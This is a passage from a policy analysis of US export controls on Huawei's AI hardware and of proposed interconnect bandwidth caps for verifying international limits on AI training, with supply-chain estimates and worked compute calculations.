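The network also needs a lot of silicon. The two network tiers of CloudMatrix 384 contain 448 switch chips, more than one for every AI chip.

Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes these switch chips for Huawei through shell companies, and that Huawei is stockpiling them. They cite a teardown for the Ascend dies but not for the switch chips. Their claim is plausible because a switch chip is harder for a manufacturer to recognise as suspicious than an AI chip. It does little arithmetic, so it would not reach the performance thresholds. It also would not trigger the warning sign that the Bureau introduced in 2023, which covers designs with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. SemiAnalysis considers the checks on TSMC's customers inadequate. If a stricter check forced Huawei to have the switches made at SMIC, they would compete with Ascend dies for the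 same production lines.

Optical modules are probably the hardest part to restrict. SemiAnalysis counts domestic production of networking equipment among China's strengths, and Chinese companies such as Innolight and Eoptolink are among the world's largest makers of optical modules. American companies are stronger in some of the components, especially the signal-processing chips that clean up data inside a module. But SemiAnalysis identifies the nearly 7,000 modules in CloudMatrix 384 as linear pluggable optics, which have no such chip. Export controls could still target the lasers, but it is unclear who makes them for Huawei.

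None of the US thresholds for AI chips applies to optical modules. The 2022 rule lists equipment that connects computers at more than 80 megabytes per second, but only under anti-terrorism controls, which apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea but not to China. Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist, the Entity List, since 2019, so American companies need a licence to sell it even ordinary parts. The listing does not prevent Huawei from buying modules from Chinese companies.

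### Counting the parts

Huawei would need about 230 Ascend 910Cs to match the BF16 speed of one GB200 NVL72 (about 180 PFLOPS), based on SemiAnalysis's figure of 0.78 PFLOPS per chip.

| For 180 PFLOPS in BF16 | Ascend 910C | Blackwell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 230 | 72 | 3.2 |
| Compute dies | 460 | 144 | 3.2 |
| HBM stacks | 1,840 | 576 | 3.2 |
| HBM capacity | 29 TB | 14 TB | 2.1 |
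| HBM bandwidth | 736 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1.3 |

To match the arithmetic throughput of Nvidia's rack, Huawei needs 230 chips with more than three times as many memory stacks. Some of the extra memory is useful, because its added capacity and bandwidth help in serving models. A customer who cares only about memory bandwidth could match Nvidia's rack with 180 chips and 1,440 stacks, 2.5 times Nvidia's number.

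Huawei needs more parts than Nvidia to reach the same speed, so it is more vulnerable to limits on quantity. The 910C and Nvidia's Blackwell each use eight memory stacks. If Huawei had turned all 13 million stacks into 910Cs, their combined BF16 speed would have matched that of about 500,000 Blackwells. Nvidia could have made 1.6 million Blackwells from the same number of stacks.

The shortage already shows in what Huawei makes. Epoch AI estimated that it would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and broke them down by the source of their memory:

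| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, and the exact mix is uncertain. On these numbers, total production almost doubles from 800,000 in 2025, but only 750,000 of the new chips have HBM. The 430,000 910Cs would be enough for about 1,100 more CloudMatrix systems. Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile runs out by the end of 2026, so later supernodes would have to use newer chips and other memory.

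The 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expected from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches only 6%. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power. Building larger supernodes doesn't change how many chips Huawei makes or how powerful each one is. But 880,000 H100-equivalents are enough for many large clusters, so the controls limit China's total computing power more than they limit what its best-supplied companies can build.

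Estimates of Huawei's output have differed widely. Moolenaar's letter cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis said a figure of 200,000 was far too low and put the year's production at 805,000. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, because the government's figure was for what Huawei could manufacture "indigenously", while SemiAnalysis included chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory. The difference matters for a proposal like Moolenaar's, which would set export limits according to how much China can produce.

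### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Critics argue that the controls encourage the competition they are meant to prevent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has often made this case, and it came up as soon as the first rule appeared. One comment the Bureau published in 2023 came from a member of Congress, who passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American chips.

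There is evidence for this view. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, after spending almost nothing in 2022. It also responded to the memory shortage by designing a chip, the 950PR, that uses slower memory instead of HBM. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's higher estimate depends largely on the 950PR. But the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei intends it mainly for prefill, so it only partly replaces the older chip.

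SemiAnalysis argues that China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls and would continue without them. On this view, selling China more Nvidia chips only helps it through the shortage until its own factories catch up. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026, but more than five million if it had enough HBM for all the dies SMIC could make. The higher figure depends on a generous forecast for SMIC, and SemiAnalysis openly campaigns for stricter controls. Nvidia has a financial interest in looser ones, having sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement began.

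The disagreement is partly about different controls. A ban on finished Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei, which gains revenue and experience with their software. A ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and manufacturing tools limits how many chips Huawei can deliver. As long as memory limits production, extra demand cannot raise Huawei's output much, so the critics' argument is stronger against bans on finished chips than against controls on parts. Epoch AI concluded that the controls had not stopped Huawei but had made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive".

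The memory shortage will ease. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. How fast it falls depends partly on controls on manufacturing tools, and in September 2025 the Chinese memory maker CXMT was still not on the US Entity List. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese memory alone to remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

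## Would a cap on bandwidth between groups of chips still prevent large training runs?

A cap on bandwidth between groups of chips could still stop a company from joining several supernodes into one training cluster. It would do much less to limit training inside a single supernode, which matters because Huawei's newest designs are so large.

A cap on bandwidth between groups of chips, called an interconnect limit, needs the other country's agreement, unlike an export control. If two governments agreed to stop training more powerful models, each would want evidence that the other's data centres were only running existing ones. An interconnect limit could provide some of that evidence.

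### How the limit would work

Kulp and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024 under the name "Fixed Set". The manufacturer would build chips so that a small set had fast links to one another but could not easily be networked with other chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adapted the idea to chips already in use by proposing special networking equipment around each group.

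The limit relies on a large difference in what has to cross the boundary. When several groups each hold a copy of a model and train it together, they must exchange gradients, which take up about as much space as the model. When they serve the model, each copy works alone, and little more than text goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart estimated both flows for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, in groups of 128 H100 chips:

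- **Training.** Each group sends and receives about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction.
- **Serving.** Each group takes in about 85 kilobytes of text per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. The proposed cap was one megabit per second (125 kB/s), low enough to slow even training methods that communicate far less than usual. A cap cannot make training across groups impossible, so the goal was to make it perhaps 100 times slower. At one megabit per second, loading the model into a group's memory would take 75 days, so operators would need short periods at full speed, for example once every 48 hours.

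### A test on four chips

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no such restriction yet existed. In July, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) described a working prototype in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They ran different workloads on four Nvidia A100 chips, split evenly between two nodes, and recorded the traffic between the nodes.

| Workload | Traffic between the two nodes |
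|---|---|
| Training a language model | 2–3 GB/s |
| Serving text | about 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Proposed cap | 1 MB/s |

This cap is in megabytes rather than megabits, so it is eight times as high as the one Scher and Thiergart suggested, but ordinary training still exceeded it by a factor of at least 2,000. Training designed to communicate much less was also clearly distinguishable from serving.

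The test was small, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge its limits. Each model fit on one or two chips, so its internal traffic never had to cross the boundary during serving. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. They also left open whether a cap would catch reinforcement learning, a form of training that consists largely of running the model and so looks more like serving.

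Their most important caveat for Huawei's systems is that the cap does not prevent training inside a group. This hardly mattered in their test, because a group of two A100s can't train anything large, but it matters a great deal if the group is a supernode.

### Huawei's groups are growing

Huawei says the successor to CloudMatrix 384, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. The machine Huawei showed in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 chips in 16 racks and a speed of 1 EFLOPS in FP8 (凤凰网科技, *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署*, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone has a larger one. A report for the state news agency Xinhua gave 1,024 chips as the maximum for this generation (董 and 白, *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, 2026).

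The generation after that will use the Ascend 960 chip, due in 2027. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) describes a system on Huawei's roadmap with 15,488 chips, which would fill 220 racks and about 2,200 square metres. In September 2026, Huawei announced a smaller version, the Atlas 960E, with 4,096 chips and 8 EFLOPS in FP8 (Huawei, 2026).

The Atlas 960E also addresses the main weakness of CloudMatrix 384, its thousands of optical modules. It has 5,500 "near-packaged" optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the chip. Huawei says they replace 48,000 ordinary modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time the system runs between faults. TechNode put the number of modules at 40,000, but Huawei's figure is more consistent with the engines' stated capacity of 7.2 terabits per second each. If the engines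 work as advertised, the cost and unreliability of optics will limit the size of a supernode much less than they did in 2025.

A larger network would need more hardware per chip, however. CloudMatrix 384 already uses every port in its two tiers of switches, so a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips would need at least one more tier of the same switches. At CloudMatrix's rate of 14 optical modules per chip, 8,192 chips would need about 115,000 modules. A third tier would roughly double that, even before allowing for the Ascend 950's faster links.

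Huawei instead uses a hierarchy. According to Epoch AI, each rack of the Atlas 950 joins 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. The advertised bandwidth of about 1 TB/s per chip in each direction is the capacity of each chip's connection to the network. The bandwidth between chips in different pods may be lower, because many chips share the links along the way. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the two halves of the machine, which would show how much lower it is.

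A cap would make the supernode harder to program, but it would not stop a training run. Bandwidth is lower between Nvidia racks than within them, but companies already train models across many racks by keeping the heaviest traffic inside each one. Huawei's software can do the same.

### How much training fits inside one group

A simple calculation illustrates how much training would still be possible under a cap around a whole supernode. It assumes that the chips run for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. The 40% figure is slightly optimistic for CloudMatrix 384, on which the Shenzhen team mentioned earlier reached 34%.

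For CloudMatrix 384, 300 PFLOPS × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds is about 9 × 10²³ operations. The last column uses DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, as the comparison. Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Group | Peak speed | Operations in 90 days | Time to match DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 0.3 EFLOPS (BF16) | 9 × 10²³ | 11 months |
| Atlas 950, 1,024 chips | 1 EFLOPS (FP8) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 months |
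| Atlas 950, 8,192 chips | 8 EFLOPS (FP8) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 12 days |
| Atlas 960E, 4,096 chips | 8 EFLOPS (FP8) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 12 days |

The number formats differ, but the comparison with the newer machines is reasonable because DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in FP8. The 384 chips also have enough memory. Training a 671-billion-parameter model takes about 11 terabytes at a typical 16 bytes per parameter, plus working data, and the chips have 49 terabytes.

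The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. One CloudMatrix 384 would need more than two and a half years to perform that many, while a full Atlas 950 would need 36 days. A cap on bandwidth between supernodes would therefore still have constrained training on the CloudMatrix 384 in 2025, at least for models above the EU threshold, but it would barely constrain training on the Atlas 950, the largest machine in Huawei's current generation.

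Traffic at the boundary would not reveal a training run contained within one group. No gradients leave the group, and Scher and Thiergart estimated that a group takes in about 45 kB/s of text during training, less than a group serving a model to users.

### Where could the boundary go?

A smaller group would restrict training more, but it could also interfere with serving models. The prototype used Nvidia chips, so what follows is an inference from Huawei's published designs and test results.

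A cap of 1 MB/s around each eight-chip node of CloudMatrix 384 would make it impossible to serve DeepSeek-R1 the way Huawei did in its test. That test spread one copy of the model's experts over 160 chips, or 20 nodes, and each token generated about 170 kilobytes of traffic at every layer with experts. At the measured rate of 1,943 tokens per second per chip, a node sends about 2.5 GB/s to other nodes for *each* of these layers. A single layer produces as much traffic as the training runs in the prototype, and the model has dozens of them, so a monitor that measured only volume would misclassify this serving as training.

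The operator could instead serve each copy of the model from one node. DeepSeek-R1 would fit, since it takes up about 670 gigabytes in 8-bit form and a node has 1,024 gigabytes of memory. But each die would then hold 16 experts per layer instead of one, which would lose much of the benefit of Huawei's design. A larger model, such as the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would not fit in a node at 8 bits.

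Nvidia's customers would face less of a conflict between limiting training and serving models well, because a boundary around an NVL72 rack leaves its fast network intact. Huawei's weaker chips need a fast network that connects more chips to serve a model well, and connecting that many chips also lets one group do a lot of training.

A cap around the whole supernode would interfere little with serving, though 1 MB/s would be slightly too low. The 256 chips in Huawei's test processed about 850,000 tokens per second in total, which at two bytes per token is 1.7 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for a 72-chip Nvidia group, 1.4 MB/s, is also above their cap. Raising the cap would do little to help large training runs. Even at 10 MB/s, a single exchange of full gradients for DeepSeek-R1 would take a day and a half, while ordinary training needs one every few seconds.

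Stored context is harder to handle under a cap because it has to pass from the prefill chips to the decode chips and is far larger than the text. Both sets of chips would therefore have to be in the same group. Huawei is also moving this data farther from the chips. 黄 (2026), in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*, described a separate storage system, the OceanStor M900, that holds petabytes of stored context and connects to the supernodes over the Unified Bus. A strict cap at the edge of the supernode would cut the chips off from this storage.

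#### Caps at the rack

For the Atlas 950, the rack looks like the best compromise for the size of a group. Its 64 chips have 8 to 9 terabytes of memory, enough to serve a model with trillions of parameters at 8 bits. In 90 days they could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, so a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take them four years. Inspectors could also see the boundary between groups, since 陶 reports that the links inside a rack are electrical and those between racks are optical.

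CloudMatrix 384 has no such boundary between groups of chips, because even neighbouring nodes in a rack communicate through separate racks of switches. Technicians could in theory create one by moving cables. Twelve nodes have 192 links into each of the network's seven sub-planes, and four of the 16 switch chips in each sub-plane have 192 ports between them. The machine would then split into four groups of 96 chips, which would communicate at full speed within each group but have no Unified Bus connection to the other groups. The groups' other two networks would still need a cap, and Huawei would have to rearrange its serving software, which used 160 chips for decoding alone, more than the 96 in a group.

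#### Limits on group size

An agreement would also have to define how large a group may be, and chip count is a poor measure. The 128 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example are about as fast in BF16 as 168 Ascend 910Cs or 51 Blackwells. A limit of 128 chips would therefore allow a much faster group with Nvidia's Blackwells than with Huawei's 910Cs, and it would become looser with each new generation of chips. Limiting a group's total arithmetic speed would avoid this. If the limit were the speed of 128 H100s, Huawei's 160-chip decode group would just fit, but not together with the 96 chips that process prompts.

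Limiting the size of groups would not by itself prevent large training runs. According to 黄, Huawei simulated a cluster of 100,000 chips and found that utilisation was 2.75 times as high with 4,096-chip supernodes as with eight-chip servers. Huawei presented this as an argument for supernodes, but it also means that the cluster of eight-chip servers ran at more than a third of the supernode cluster's speed. Only a severe cap on bandwidth between groups would slow training by a factor of 100. Under such a cap, the size of each group would determine how much training could still be done inside it.

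### Who could install and inspect it?

The United States could require a limiter on Nvidia's chips as a condition of export, but it has no such power over Huawei's chips. Limiting those would need the Chinese government's consent and Huawei's help.

Scher and Thiergart had in mind an agreement between the United States and China, and assumed that either government might cheat. They proposed networking equipment with a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting, which inspectors could check through cameras and random visits. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment before delivery or hidden a radio transmitter in a group of chips. They would not need to see code, data or model parameters, which makes the proposal easier for both sides to accept. Scher and Thiergart thought it could be ready in less than two years.

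On CloudMatrix 384, the work needed to enforce a cap would depend on whether it applied around the whole supernode or around each node. The Unified Bus does not extend beyond the supernode, so a cap around the supernode would have to cover only the scale-out connections of its 384 chips and the ordinary data-centre connections of its 48 nodes. A cap around each node would also have to cover a total of 5,376 Unified Bus uplinks.

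The newer machines are harder to inspect. Huawei says customers can connect several Atlas 960E systems with either the Unified Bus or an Ethernet-based network, in clusters of up to a million chips. An inspector therefore could not tell from the type of link where one group ends and the next begins. 陶 also reports that all-optical switches connect the racks of the Atlas 950. These switches redirect light without reading the data, so they can disconnect a rack completely but cannot limit it to one megabyte per second. The limiter would have to be a separate device, and inspectors would need assurance that nobody could bypass it by reconnecting the racks.

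Installing the prototype's software would not be enough, because it reads traffic counters on each node's Ethernet card and internal PCIe connections, whereas Unified Bus data travels between AI chips without passing through a CPU or an Ethernet card. The readings would have to come from Huawei's own chips or switches. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies the related risk that, in a version it calls the "fixed pod", an adversary might compromise the root of trust, a secure component in each group that controls which chips may connect. In a Chinese data centre, Huawei would probably supply this component, so foreign inspectors would have to examine its design and manufacture or insist on a jointly built alternative.

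Even a perfectly enforced cap would not restrict what a large supernode computes internally. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends fixed-set limits only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computing over time. An 8,192-chip Atlas 950 could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in 12 days, so inspectors would need to account for what it ran from week to week. That could require access to operators' records or to the workloads themselves, which a bandwidth cap was meant to make unnecessary.
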